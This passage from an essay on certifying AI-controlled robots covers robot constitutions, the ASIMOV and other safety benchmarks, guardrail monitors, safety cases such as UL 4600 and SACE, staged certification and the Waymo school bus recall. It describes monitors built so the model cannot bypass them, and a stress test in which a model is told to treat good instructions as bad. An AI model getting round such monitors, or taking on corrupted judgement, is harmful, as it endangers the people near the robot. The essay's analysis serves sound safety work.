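| Reasoning model | Can choose somewhere else or ask | May respond too late |
| Action model | Depends on what it learned in training | Depends on what it learned in training |
| Conventional controller | Detects nothing wrong | Can stop the arm |

The controller does not stop the robot from putting the teddy bear on the hob, because the robot is putting down a light object gently without hitting anything. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the teddy bear a matter of decision safety and the swinging arm a matter of action safety. A robot needs both, which is why Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends connecting an action model to a reasoning model and to low-level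 safety controllers.

A robot can plan a task well and fail to carry it out. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a robot that recognises a new cup may still not know how to grip it. In *Gemini Robotics 2*, Utomo (2026), writing for a company that sells customer-service AI, reproduces DeepMind's figures for the new reasoning model. It scored 74% when a person remotely controlled the robot by following the model's instructions, but 60% when an action model controlled the robot. Utomo says this is because the person recovers from a bad grasp and fills in what the instructions leave out. People may also be better at controlling robot hands.

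### Robot constitutions

Sermanet and colleagues wanted written rules for robots but doubted that people could think of enough. They started with photographs of ordinary homes and offices. For each photograph, a model proposed a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child, and an image generator made the change. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for a robot in that scene, with rules to prevent the bad ones. For a picture of a table with a chainsaw added, it wrote the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

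Software combines such rules into a "constitution", which the robot's model receives with every request. To improve a rule, a language model generates a situation in which following it would be wrong, then amends the rule to allow for that situation. For example, Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which would rule out life-saving surgery, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm. McCarthy's inventive dunce raised the same sort of objection about the rowing boat, but here a model generates thousands of objections to improve the rules. If it produces no more, however, the rules may still have flaws that it failed to find.

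The researchers compared 339 constitutions by how often a model using them agreed with people about which instructions were undesirable. The best agreed 84.3% of the time, but this figure is the average of two quite different tests:

| | No constitution | Best constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Model working normally | 83.6% | 87.7% |
| Model told to treat good as bad | 33.6% | 80.9% |

The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is long out of date, so its scores are weak evidence about current robots, but the comparison is still useful. The constitution added only about four percentage points to what the model scored using its existing common sense. Even that gain may be overstated, because without a constitution the model had to answer a vaguer question. The constitution helped far more when somebody had corrupted the model's judgement. It was also about 298,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short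 novel, which makes it hard for a hospital to review. Amending a constitution does not always help either, as ten rounds of amendment lowered the average score of Asimov's own laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

In a live demonstration, a model flagged cutting a banana as a violation because its constitution protected fragile items. A cook would have known that the rule wasn't meant to prevent cutting food. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no constitution can be perfect and that a robot needs common sense to interpret one. They offer theirs for research only, not for uses that require safety guarantees. The advantage of a constitution over a neural network's weights is that people can read and edit it. A hospital, for example, can add a line about resuscitations.

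### The ASIMOV benchmarks

The same group built a series of tests called ASIMOV to measure how well models understand physical danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which has three parts.

The injury questions are based on American hospital records. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. A model rewrites each record as a short scenario and proposes an action for a robot, such as telling the grandmother. The model being tested must predict which injury is likely, how severe it would be, and whether the robot's action would make it more or less likely. Five people answered the same questions to establish the correct answers.

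The video questions use generated clips of five to ten seconds in which a safe situation may become dangerous. The model has to identify the last moment when a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury.

For the constraint questions, the model receives a picture and a statement of the robot's limits, for example that each arm can carry 10 kg and both together 20 kg. It must point to the objects the robot may lift, and fails if it points to a forbidden one. This is close to what Collins calls somatic knowledge. People know roughly what they can carry, but a model trained on human writing has to apply the limits of an unfamiliar body. In September 2025 every model tested broke the limits in more than 30% of cases, and the leading models did worst on limits involving the shape and type of the gripper.

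The results have since improved enormously. Utomo gives these scores from DeepMind's release in July 2026:

| Model | Followed safety instructions | Detected people within one metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (April 2026) | 47.2% | 51.1% |

IT Brief UK links DeepMind's safety claim to the second ASIMOV benchmark, though the test may have changed since 2025. The table supports the case for learned common sense. DeepMind's robot model went from failing about half the safety instructions to failing one in 48 within four months. Two general-purpose models also easily beat DeepMind's robot model from April.

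*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced another test, ASIMOV-Agentic. It measures whether a reasoning model refuses to trigger an unsafe action, recognizes when a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. This is much closer to what the porter does when a nurse gives him a confusing instruction.

### Benchmarks that score what a robot does

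A model can correctly answer a question about a hazard and still create that hazard when it controls a robot, so researchers have begun to judge the robot's behaviour as well as the model's answers.

*Inspect Robots* (2026) put six recent language models in control of a real two-armed robot in October and gave them four unsafe instructions, involving a doll, a burner, a toaster and a brick. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object. This is good evidence that common sense about harm can affect what a robot's arms do, although whether it is wrong to cut up a doll also depends on who owns it. But refusing in most trials is not enough for anyone who wants to rely on refusal, and four instructions are a very small test.

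Refusing is often the wrong response. A robot already holding a pan of boiling water can't avoid the danger by refusing. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) criticises tests that accept only "yes" or "no" for this reason, and also scores decisions about whether a robot should recover by itself or hand over to a person.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) examines everything that happens on the way to completing a task. It expresses safety rules in a form of temporal logic that gives each run a number as well as a pass or fail. Suppose a rule says that the contact force f must never exceed 20 newtons. The score for a run is then

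min over time of (20 − f)

If the force peaks at 12 newtons, the score is 8. If it peaks at 26, the score is −6, and the tester can see how badly the robot broke the rule.

In June 2026 the benchmark's developers tested action models against such rules in simulation. Fifteen of the models completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, yet between 18% and 28% of their runs were unsafe. In a simulated kitchen, 38% to 56% of the successful runs broke at least one rule. Many of these violations are probably minor, since the rules cover disturbing a nearby object as well as pressing too hard. Still, a robot that knocks over a glass on half its trips to the cupboard lacks a porter's common sense, however well its reasoning model answers questions about glasses.

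Supporters can answer that action models are the less mature half of the system and that the same rules can help train them. In a case study in *SafeVLA-Bench*, further training improved safety. The results show that a high score for a reasoning model doesn't carry over to the action model it directs, so each needs its own test.

### Turning judgements into limits

Kim and colleagues propose a separate safety guardrail with two gates, rather than relying on the reasoning model or the action model for safety. The first gate examines the plan and sends it back if a step looks inappropriate. The second checks every movement against physical limits before the motors receive it, and the model cannot bypass it.

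A reasoning model and a controller can work together. Suppose a robot is carrying soup past a toddler. The model recognises a hot liquid and a small child, and software turns this into limits, such as tilting the bowl by no more than 10 degrees and staying 1.5 metres from the child. The controller can enforce both limits many times a second without identifying the soup, and a certifier can test that enforcement thoroughly. But if the model misidentifies the soup as cold custard, the software will set the wrong limits and the controller will enforce them.

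Language models can also help earlier, by reading safety standards and drafting the limits. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, gave a model ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, and told it to act as a senior safety expert. The result was a condition for the distance, d, between a robot and a person:

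d ≥ v × T + 1.5 × b

Here v is the greatest speed at which they could approach each other, T is the delay between the camera image and the stop signal, and b is the robot's braking distance. The language model is used only at the design stage. While the robot is running, two small computers check the condition independently, and either can stop the robot if the other fails.

An example shows why Huang and colleagues require engineers to verify the draft. Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre a second towards someone walking towards it at 1.6, and the delay is 0.1 seconds. The arm takes 0.4 seconds to brake, during which it travels 0.2 metres. The condition requires 2.6 × 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.56 metres. But the person walks another 0.64 metres while the arm is braking, so if they start 0.56 metres apart, they collide while the arm is still moving. The condition would be adequate if people stood still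 as soon as the robot began to brake. K is missing the statement that they may keep walking, which is the kind of omission Jackson warned about, and it is easy to overlook because the formula looks reasonable.

A larger margin would solve this. The method also has an advantage over asking a model for its judgement during operation, because engineers can check a short formula before anyone is near the robot. Huang and colleagues mention similar systems, including SafeGate, which takes its constraints from ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, and blocks commands that would break them. These systems can formalise only what the standard contains, so they don't recover knowledge that its writers left to the operator.

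### Noticing the hazard in time

A one-second delay in remembering the rule about resuscitations is enough to put a porter in the doorway. DeepMind measured how precisely its new reasoning model can identify the moment when something happens in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Hansen and Xu report an average error of 0.96 seconds. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second covers more than 1.3 metres in that time, which is further than the one-metre distance in the proximity test. Utomo adds that the streaming version of the model accepts only one camera image a second.

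For pouring coffee, this may be good enough. Hansen and Xu also report that the model stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and restarts it only when the area is clear. The better reply is that the model doesn't have to be fast, because a laser scanner or similar sensor can stop the robot within a fraction of a second of someone stepping in front of it, while the model assesses less urgent matters, such as whether the person looks distressed. This works for collisions, but not for sudden hazards that the robot can recognize only by understanding what is happening, such as a child grabbing the medicine from an open drawer.

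The robot must also see the hazard. In July, Claude Opus 5 followed 95.9% of written safety instructions but correctly answered only 77.1% of the questions about nearby people. The two tests differ in difficulty, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that understanding a rule is no longer the main obstacle for such models.

Several new benchmarks concentrate on perception. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) has 66 basic scenarios, in which testers can change the lighting, move the camera or hide part of the scene. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), which covers 47 robots of nine types, compares how a model performs with full access to the simulator's data and with only the robot's own sensors. This comparison is useful to engineers because a robot that avoids the hot hob only when the simulator reports its temperature needs a better sensor, and more common sense wouldn't help. Microsoft's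 *AsgardBench* found that models also need to keep better track of what has changed from one step to the next. A hob that was cold when the robot entered the kitchen may be hot when it comes back with the teddy bear.

### Cases nobody thought of

Learned common sense is most attractive for situations that no designer listed. The hospital shuttle's operational design domain did not include flooded roads, but a vision and language model could probably recognise a flood and work out that driving into it is a bad idea. Hand-written rules have no equivalent, because a designer has to think of floods first. This is the strongest reason to believe that the old problem has become easier.

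Hospital records also help with testing because they describe accidents that engineers would be unlikely to think of, such as a mother mistakenly giving her ten-year-old daughter a teaspoon of synthetic dye. But these are accidents that people have, and a robot may cause different ones, just as an automated golf cart can wear a track in the grass that no human driver would. Kim and colleagues add that real data about robots contain very few catastrophes, so models have little data on the situations where mistakes matter most.

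A model can also look for the gaps itself. In *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025), from the University of Michigan and NASA, started with a minimal description of a robot's job. In each round, a simple program generated questions about the description's assumptions, ChatGPT suggested additions, and a researcher chose a few to develop. They repeated this for eight settings, from a lunar base to a house with children and pets. On 200 planning tasks for the setting they studied most closely, a science mission on Mars, the descriptions stopped improving after about six rounds.

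An engineering team could do this in an afternoon, and it would surely add some rows to the table of things the porter does unasked. The levelling-off shows only that further suggestions no longer helped with those 200 tasks. Something important could still have been missing, and Sheetz and colleagues say their method does not solve the problem of unknown unknowns.

Researchers exclude some of the hardest cases when they choose what to test. Jindal and colleagues dropped injury scenarios on which their raters disagreed, which makes sense because a question without an agreed answer can't be marked. But collective tacit knowledge matters most when the right behaviour is delicate. The raters would probably have disagreed about whether the porter should speak to the family by the lift or leave them alone, so a model could score 100% on a test that didn't measure its tact.

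### What a certifier can do with a score

Suppose a model answers all 319 of the ASIMOV injury scenarios correctly. By the same reasoning as for miles driven without a death, a certifier could be 95% confident that its true error rate on such scenarios is below about 0.9%. At that limit, a hospital robot that makes 200 such judgements a day would get nearly two wrong each day. More correct answers would lower the limit, but only for situations that resemble the questions.

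Training can also raise a score more than it improves judgement. In 2025 Jindal and colleagues trained a model on only 200 examples, which they had produced in the same way as the constraint test, and it then broke fewer limits than any other model they compared. It is encouraging for developers that they can fix a known weakness with so few examples, but a certifier would want to see the model tested on examples that someone else produced.

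The tested model also gets replaced. According to Utomo, DeepMind planned to withdraw the April version of its reasoning model at the end of August. A hospital whose robot depended on it would have needed new evidence within about four months. The replacement was much better on average, but it could still make new mistakes on ward 4.

Industrial buyers need evidence about the whole machine. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026), a survey led from Siemens, compares 324 models that can control robot arms against 149 criteria for industrial use, including safety, speed and cost. Even the best model meets only a fraction of them. *ARC* makes a related objection to ASIMOV-Agentic. The benchmark tests how a model behaves, but a certifier also has to decide what a particular robot may do at a particular site. This gap is real, though pointing it out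 also helps *ARC* make the case for its own scheme for that decision.

Google DeepMind doesn't offer its scores as grounds for certification. Its document *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which sets out the model's intended uses, forbids safety-critical work, including healthcare and any job in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. That would probably rule out delivering medicine to ward 4. A certifier could hardly ignore these terms, even if the company wrote them mainly to limit its liability.

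Supporters reply that the model doesn't have to be good enough on its own. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others cover. If a reasoning model and a separate check each miss 7% of hazards, only about 0.5% get past both, provided their mistakes are unrelated. If both use the same camera and the corridor is dark, they may miss the same hazards, and as many as 7% could get past both. A certifier who accepts this reply needs evidence about how the safeguards fail together, which no single model's score can provide.

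## The case for approving a safety argument instead of a specification

Even with evidence about how a robot's safeguards fail together, someone has to argue that the test scores, the design and the way people use the robot show that it is acceptably safe. Many safety engineers think certifiers should approve that argument rather than a specification that everyone has to treat as complete when it isn't. The developer would state the argument's assumptions and revise the argument whenever one proved false.

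Existing certification also relies on an argument, though often an unwritten one. Alves and colleagues give the example of DO-178C, a guideline for aircraft software that lists the activities a company must carry out and the evidence it must keep, but not the reasons these make the software safe. Decades of experience with conventional software support those reasons. But a learned component has only training examples instead of a requirement, so a company could complete many of the listed activities and find out little about whether the component is safe.

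### Claims, argument and evidence

Engineers call the written explanation a safety case. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition, under which the case holds only "for a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case for using a robot on one hospital ward therefore doesn't cover using it in the hospital car park.

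The argument divides a large claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. In a simple example from Koopman (2021), the large claim is that a car avoids pedestrians. The smaller claims are that it detects them, that it steers round those it detects, and that it stops if it can't steer round them. Tests, analysis or simulations support each smaller claim.

Alves and colleagues hold evidence and reasoning to different standards. Evidence can't make a claim certain, so reviewers have to judge whether it is strong enough. Once they accept the smaller claims, the larger one should follow logically, as R must from K and S. Most other approaches require only that the smaller claims strongly suggest the larger one. The stricter rule makes omissions easier to find, because a reviewer only has to think of one situation in which the smaller claims are true and the larger one is false.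 For instance, Koopman's car might detect a pedestrian and stop, but too late.

### A resuscitation on ward 4

Suppose the engineers of the medicine robot want to show that it does not delay staff who are resuscitating a patient. The porter used to take care of this himself. Their argument might begin like this, with invented figures:

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The robot receives an emergency alarm within five seconds. | 300 test alarms, all received in time |
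| Within ten seconds of receiving it, the robot is clear of beds and doorways. | Timed trials from 40 places on the ward |
| When there is no alarm, the robot never stops in a doorway. | A map that marks doorways as places where it may not park |

The 300 alarms give 95% confidence that the robot misses fewer than about 1% of alarms, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But a nurse who finds that a patient isn't breathing may shout for help before anyone presses the alarm. The third claim is meant to cover that delay, but its evidence is weak. The robot's specification makes it stop for anything in its way, so if several people run to the bed while it is passing through the doorway, it will stop in the doorway, where it shouldn't.

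The engineers could have the robot wait outside until the whole doorway is clear, and back out if somebody blocks it. They would then need new trials that include people running. Writing the argument down exposed a conflict between two sensible rules without anyone first having to list every possible emergency.

They could also record each time someone pushes the robot aside. If this happened more than once in 10,000 deliveries, they would investigate whether the main claim was still true, even if no patient had been harmed.

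### UL 4600

In April 2020, Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600, an American standard for judging the safety cases of driverless vehicles and other autonomous products. Its 281 pages concern the quality of the argument and don't prescribe a technology or a set of tests, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The standard covers products that have to perform safely without human intervention (UL's *Intent and key principles*), but its scope includes what people contribute outside normal operation, such as maintenance (UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023)). The third edition added driverless lorries (UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023)).

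The standard lists topics that a safety case must address but sets no pass mark. Developers must discuss each topic or explain why it doesn't apply. This helps them catch hazards they had forgotten, unless the standards committee forgot them too.

For those, UL 4600 relies on measurements taken while the product is in use, called safety performance indicators. An example would be the number of people who push the ward 4 robot aside. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that the standard requires these indicators as a way to keep checking that the safety case is valid. Frequent software updates, changes in the environment and unforeseen situations can all invalidate it. When an indicator reveals a weakness, the company can send corrected software to its whole fleet, ideally before anyone is hurt.

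The rules on who checks the safety argument are fairly relaxed. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in 2021, the assessor must be independent but can work for the same company. The assessor mainly audits whether the argument is complete and traceable, while experts in the development team assess its technical content. The developer doesn't have to publish any of it. Most developers are expected to keep using ISO 26262 or a similar standard to address malfunctions, as part of the wider argument.

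### The SACE guidance

SACE, from the University of York, gives developers more of a method. Version 1.1, issued in July 2026, has eight stages, each with a template for part of the argument. The main claim is that the robot is sufficiently safe throughout its working life. SACE divides this into one claim about the robot's safety within its defined operating conditions and another about what happens if it leaves them.

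To find hazards, engineers examine each decision the robot makes. They compare the real situation with the robot's model of it, then consider each action the robot could take. A self-driving car approaching a roundabout might enter because it hasn't detected a cyclist. It might also stop for a cyclist who isn't there, and the car behind might hit it. This method is good at finding hazards that involve no broken part, but in this example it works only if someone has already listed cyclists among the things the car could encounter.

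Hawkins and colleagues accept that no list can cover every scenario on a city street. They want developers to overlook as few scenarios as possible and to make the robot able to cope with the ones they miss. Coping usually requires backups that work in different ways, because two identical laser scanners will both miss the same glass door.

The guidance gives the example of a car that meets a flash flood, much like the hospital shuttle. The safety case has to show that the car can detect when it has left its operating conditions and then follow a strategy to minimise the risk. The car may have to rely on indirect signs, such as automatic wipers switching to their fast setting in heavy rain. According to the guidance, developers can analyse only those conditions outside the operating range "which can be imagined". A general strategy such as slowing down and pulling over might still work in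 conditions that nobody imagined, if the car detects that something is wrong.

Under SACE, a discovery at any stage can require developers to revisit earlier ones. Suppose the designers of a shuttle learn that its cameras work badly in low, bright sunlight, so it might drive too close to the pavement. They have to add a safeguard, and if they change the design, they must analyse it again for new failures. SACE covers only work done before the robot enters service, so developers would need something like UL 4600's indicators afterwards.

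### The "safe flight" monitor

A safety case is easier to defend if the most important claims are simple. Alves and colleagues propose a separate monitor that checks the aircraft, its software and its remaining pilot against a model of "safe flight". The software that flies the aircraft may need complicated logic to decide when to retract the landing gear. The monitor's rule could be much shorter:

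If the aircraft is more than 5,000 feet above the ground or flying faster than 250 knots, the landing gear is up, except in an emergency.

An aircraft that retracts its gear at 500 feet and one that waits until 4,000 both satisfy this rule, so the certifier doesn't have to decide which is better. But an aircraft that lands with its wheels up also satisfies it, so the model needs another rule for landing. Alves and colleagues require evidence that good flights rarely violate the model and that every unsafe departure violates some part of it. The second claim is much harder to support because it raises the problem of completeness again, though for a shorter document. They suggest international bodies or safety authorities could maintain a common model for all aircraft, with a supplement for each type.

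A simple monitor also allows a useful calculation. Suppose the flying software breaks a monitored rule on one flight in 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that the monitor contains any fault at all. The chance that the software breaks the rule on a given flight and the monitor misses it is then at most

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

Engineers can multiply the software's chance of failure by the chance that the monitor is imperfect, even if the two tend to fail together, because whether the monitor is imperfect doesn't change from flight to flight. The estimates of these two chances can still be related, and somebody has to act on the monitor's alarm.

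The human pilot may override an alarm and record a disagreement, which engineers later use to improve the model. So as long as there is a pilot, engineers continue to correct the written rules using the pilot's tacit knowledge.

The method suits properties that a sensor can check. For a driverless car, Alves and colleagues suggest using a map to predict a petrol station on the left and a postbox on the right, then checking that the vision system reports both. This would show that the vision system is working, but not that it would recognise a child behind a parked van. Similarly, a monitor on ward 4 could easily check that the drawer is shut while the robot is moving, but no short rule would enable it to detect that the family by the lift wants to be left alone.

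### Widening permission in stages

London and Danks would change when regulators give approval as well as what they examine. They compare driverless cars with new drugs, because in both cases nobody knows beforehand all the conditions in which the product works. American regulators approve a drug for limited uses and keep monitoring it after approval. A driverless car would likewise go through three stages:

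- In early-phase testing, developers use simulations and controlled sites to find out where the car fails.
- In transitional testing, the car drives on real roads under close supervision, starting in ideal conditions and moving on to harder ones that the testers choose.
- In confirmatory testing, the car does its intended job, at first with trained engineers supervising, while the regulator collects data on its reliability.

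The regulator would approve the vehicle for the conditions and tasks its developers designed it to handle. A delivery lorry that drives between an airport and a few depots would need a new evaluation before it could deliver to any address in the city, even if its hardware and software stayed the same. The regulator could restrict sales, require changes after approval and make companies disclose their test data, while keeping trade secrets confidential.

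Danks later helped develop this into a more mathematical scheme. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) describes permission as a list of pairs of a use and a context, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. In the paper's example, a drone delivers packages in an area where a ground delivery robot is also working. If the drone loses its wireless connection, it has to land where it is, and it might land on the robot.

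Let p₁ be the chance that the drone loses its connection and p₂ the chance that a grounded drone regains it. At first the designers know neither value and assume they are equal. Under that assumption, their model gives the drone a chance of at least about 93% of delivering the package without hitting the robot. If later tests show that p₁ and p₂ differ, the designers recalculate. They might then allow flights only where p₁ is at most 0.15. A suburb might qualify, but a city full of concrete buildings might not without a better radio or more masts. Landing on rooftops would remove the danger whatever the values, but the drone might have to wait there so long that its battery became a problem.

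The model is a small grid of squares, and the designers knew about the dangerous landing from the start. Testing can correct a doubtful number in such a model fairly easily, but the model doesn't include children running to catch the drone, so somebody has to see that happen and realise that it matters. Bakirtzis and colleagues therefore want the transitional stage to explore difficult situations instead of just confirming that the drone performs as expected.

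London and Danks acknowledge that their system would slow development, but they think the delay is justified because buyers can't judge the risk for themselves. A harder objection is that pedestrians near a test car, unlike patients in drug trials, haven't consented. London and Danks reply that some learning on public roads is unavoidable, and that a regulator able to halt the experiment is better than none. They also accept that the industry might come to control its regulator, but don't say how to prevent this.

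The comparison with drugs is weakest for software updates, because a drug keeps the same formula after approval. London and Danks want a new evaluation after any change, but a regulator could hardly repeat all three stages for each update, so it would need an argument about which old evidence still applies.

### Who uses safety cases in 2026

Safety cases are now an established approach in the development of automated cars. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (April 2026), an engineering paper, calls ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for highly automated vehicles and uses the newer UL 4600 and ISO 5083 to fill the gap. The United Nations regulation on automated driving also relies on a safety case that the manufacturer must make.

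British regulators have shown interest in safety cases for other robots. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a September 2024 workshop with six regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for nuclear sites, aviation and workplace safety. Participants expected the case for an inspection robot to state its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, cover what happens when something fails, and show that the safety system is independent of the AI and that operators can intervene. The group that discussed railways noted that human-operated systems often cope better with factors nobody controls, such as trespassers. None of the six bodies adopted a policy at the workshop.

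The staged schemes are less advanced. In 2018, London and Danks expected political resistance to them because a few developers would bear the costs while the benefits were spread across the public. Four years later, Bakirtzis and colleagues still described dynamic certification as relatively under-explored.

### When the argument is persuasive but wrong

The people who write a safety case usually want approval, so they may look harder for evidence that supports it than for evidence against it. A tidy argument can also mislead a reviewer. For example, the separation formula that a language model drafted from ISO 13849 looked reasonable but did not account for people continuing to walk.

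Alves and colleagues recommend that reviewers try to defeat the argument. On ward 4, nurses and porters would probably do this best, since they know that staff shout before they press buttons. Hawkins and colleagues want a range of experienced people to review the scenarios, and suggest that a high-risk design may need reviewers from another organisation. An in-house assessor under UL 4600 is a weaker check, particularly when nobody outside the company can read the case.

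Outside reviewers may still have the same blind spots as the people who wrote the safety argument, since they often trained in the same profession and read the same standards. For hazards that nobody has thought of, Alves and colleagues would accept a "catchall" claim with no evidence behind it, leaving an "ugly and visible incompleteness" in the argument. The claim resembles the sentence "Nothing else prevents a safe delivery", which McCarthy would have called cheating, but the safety case marks the claim as unsupported. A certifier who sees this can limit the number of robots or keep them off the children's ward.

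There is also little proof that safety cases make systems safer. Alves and colleagues concede that the older guidelines have produced safe aircraft, although nobody really understands which parts of them are responsible, and that the new method can't yet guarantee the same result. Their reply is that an argument and operating experience can strengthen each other. Suppose reviewers are 90% confident that a monitor has no fault, and that a faulty one would fail on one flight in 1,000. After 1,000 flights without a failure, their confidence should rise to

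0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 96%.

The calculation is sound, but it starts from the reviewers' opinion of the argument. It also counts only departures from the monitor's stated rules as faults, so a missing rule doesn't affect the result.

Even a flawless safety argument depends on someone deciding how safe the robot has to be. SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the engineers who judge a car's risks acceptable are usually not the people exposed to them, and they ask developers to document and communicate the reasons for their decision. Publishing those reasons helps the public to object, but it doesn't settle how much risk a pedestrian should have to accept.

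Monitoring in service will find some of the remaining gaps, though not always in time. If an overlooked hazard arises once in a million deliveries, a trial with one robot making 30 deliveries a day would take about 91 years, on average, to encounter it. A fleet of 100 such robots would encounter it in about 11 months. If one occurrence in ten hurts somebody, there is a 90% chance that the first will be a near miss, and engineers can learn from it if someone reports it. But if every occurrence hurts somebody, monitoring will not reveal the hazard until after an injury.

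Supporters can reply that a specification presumed to be complete would contain the same gap, and nobody would be looking for it. Alves and colleagues add that a crash by one automated car should lead to an improvement in all of them. Waymo's recall over its cars' behaviour around school buses is an example of a fleet-wide correction. The benefit depends on how quickly the company recognises the problem and whether its first correction works.

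## Do the gaps run out? The record of driverless taxis

Whichever approach a certifier takes, some gaps in the robot's knowledge show up only once it is at work. Supporters of fixing gaps one at a time expect them to become so rare that they hardly matter. Critics expect new ones to keep appearing for as long as the robot works among people. Driverless taxis have a long public record for checking both predictions, and statisticians have a way to estimate how much is still unseen.

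### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Suppose a taxi company logs every situation that its cars handled badly and sorts these surprises by kind. After 1,000 surprises, 120 are of a kind that appears only once. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, published an estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind:

N₁ / N = 120 / 1,000 = 12%

Here N is the number of surprises in the log and N₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. The formula works because an entry picked at random from the log can stand in for the next surprise. Its kind is absent from the other 999 entries only if it appeared exactly once, which is true of 120 of the 1,000 entries.

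The Good–Turing estimate doesn't require a list of possible surprises, or even a guess at how many kinds there are. It therefore avoids part of McCarthy's problem that people can't estimate the probability of something that has never occurred to them. It doesn't predict what the next surprise will be or whether it will hurt anyone.

How fast the 12% falls depends on how rare the unseen kinds are. If there were 472 kinds, all equally common, the company would soon have seen nearly all of them. If instead a few kinds are common and a great many are rare (a long tail), new ones keep appearing in the log. In the long tail shown here, the log has to grow fourfold to halve the chance.

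| Surprises logged | Chance the next is new, 472 equally common kinds | Chance the next is new, long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 1.4% | 8.5% |
| 4,000 | 0.02% | 6% |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 1.2% |

A growing fleet can cancel out this progress. Suppose the company fixes every kind of surprise perfectly the first time it occurs. By the time the log is four times as long, new surprises are half as frequent per mile. But if the fleet now drives four times as many miles a week, it has twice as many new surprises a week as before.

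### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding stop sign, is extended. In September 2025 a Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove round the front of it while pupils were getting off. Waymo said the lights and sign weren't visible from the car's angle, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* If so, the car had the right rule but lacked the information to apply it. A human driver with the same view might still have waited, because children getting off a school bus are a good clue that its lights are on.

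NHTSA opened an investigation in October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Meanwhile, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, were filming Waymo cars driving around stopped buses in much the same way. In November the city's school district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, 2025).

According to Waymo's recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its software is designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes computed that it was in the bus's way and moved off to let it through.

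The software contained both rules, and both are sensible. It lacked the fact that the driver of a bus with its stop arm out isn't trying to go anywhere. That seems too obvious to write down, but engineers could state it easily once they had found the problem. Waymo gave staying stopped priority over getting out of the way, and finished updating its fleet on 17 November. It filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December.

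The recall attributes 12 citations to this fault. Austin alone had counted 19 violations by then, so at least seven had another cause or one that Waymo hadn't traced. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test. Its transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). On 19 December a car slowed but did not fully stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin despite company saying software was updated* (2026). By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations.

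On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the filing, which states that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The total is confidential, and opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. According to Reuters, Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

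If Waymo's statement is complete, it is fairly strong evidence of improvement. News reports and investigators mention at least six violations in Austin between 11 December and 25 March, or about one every two school weeks. Roughly 18 school weeks passed between the start of April and the opening of the query. At the old rate, Waymo would have expected about nine more violations in that time, and the chance of none would be about e^(−9), or one in 8,000. The cars may have improved while still making mistakes that no camera filmed or that the police did not ticket.

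### The remote assistant who answered "No"

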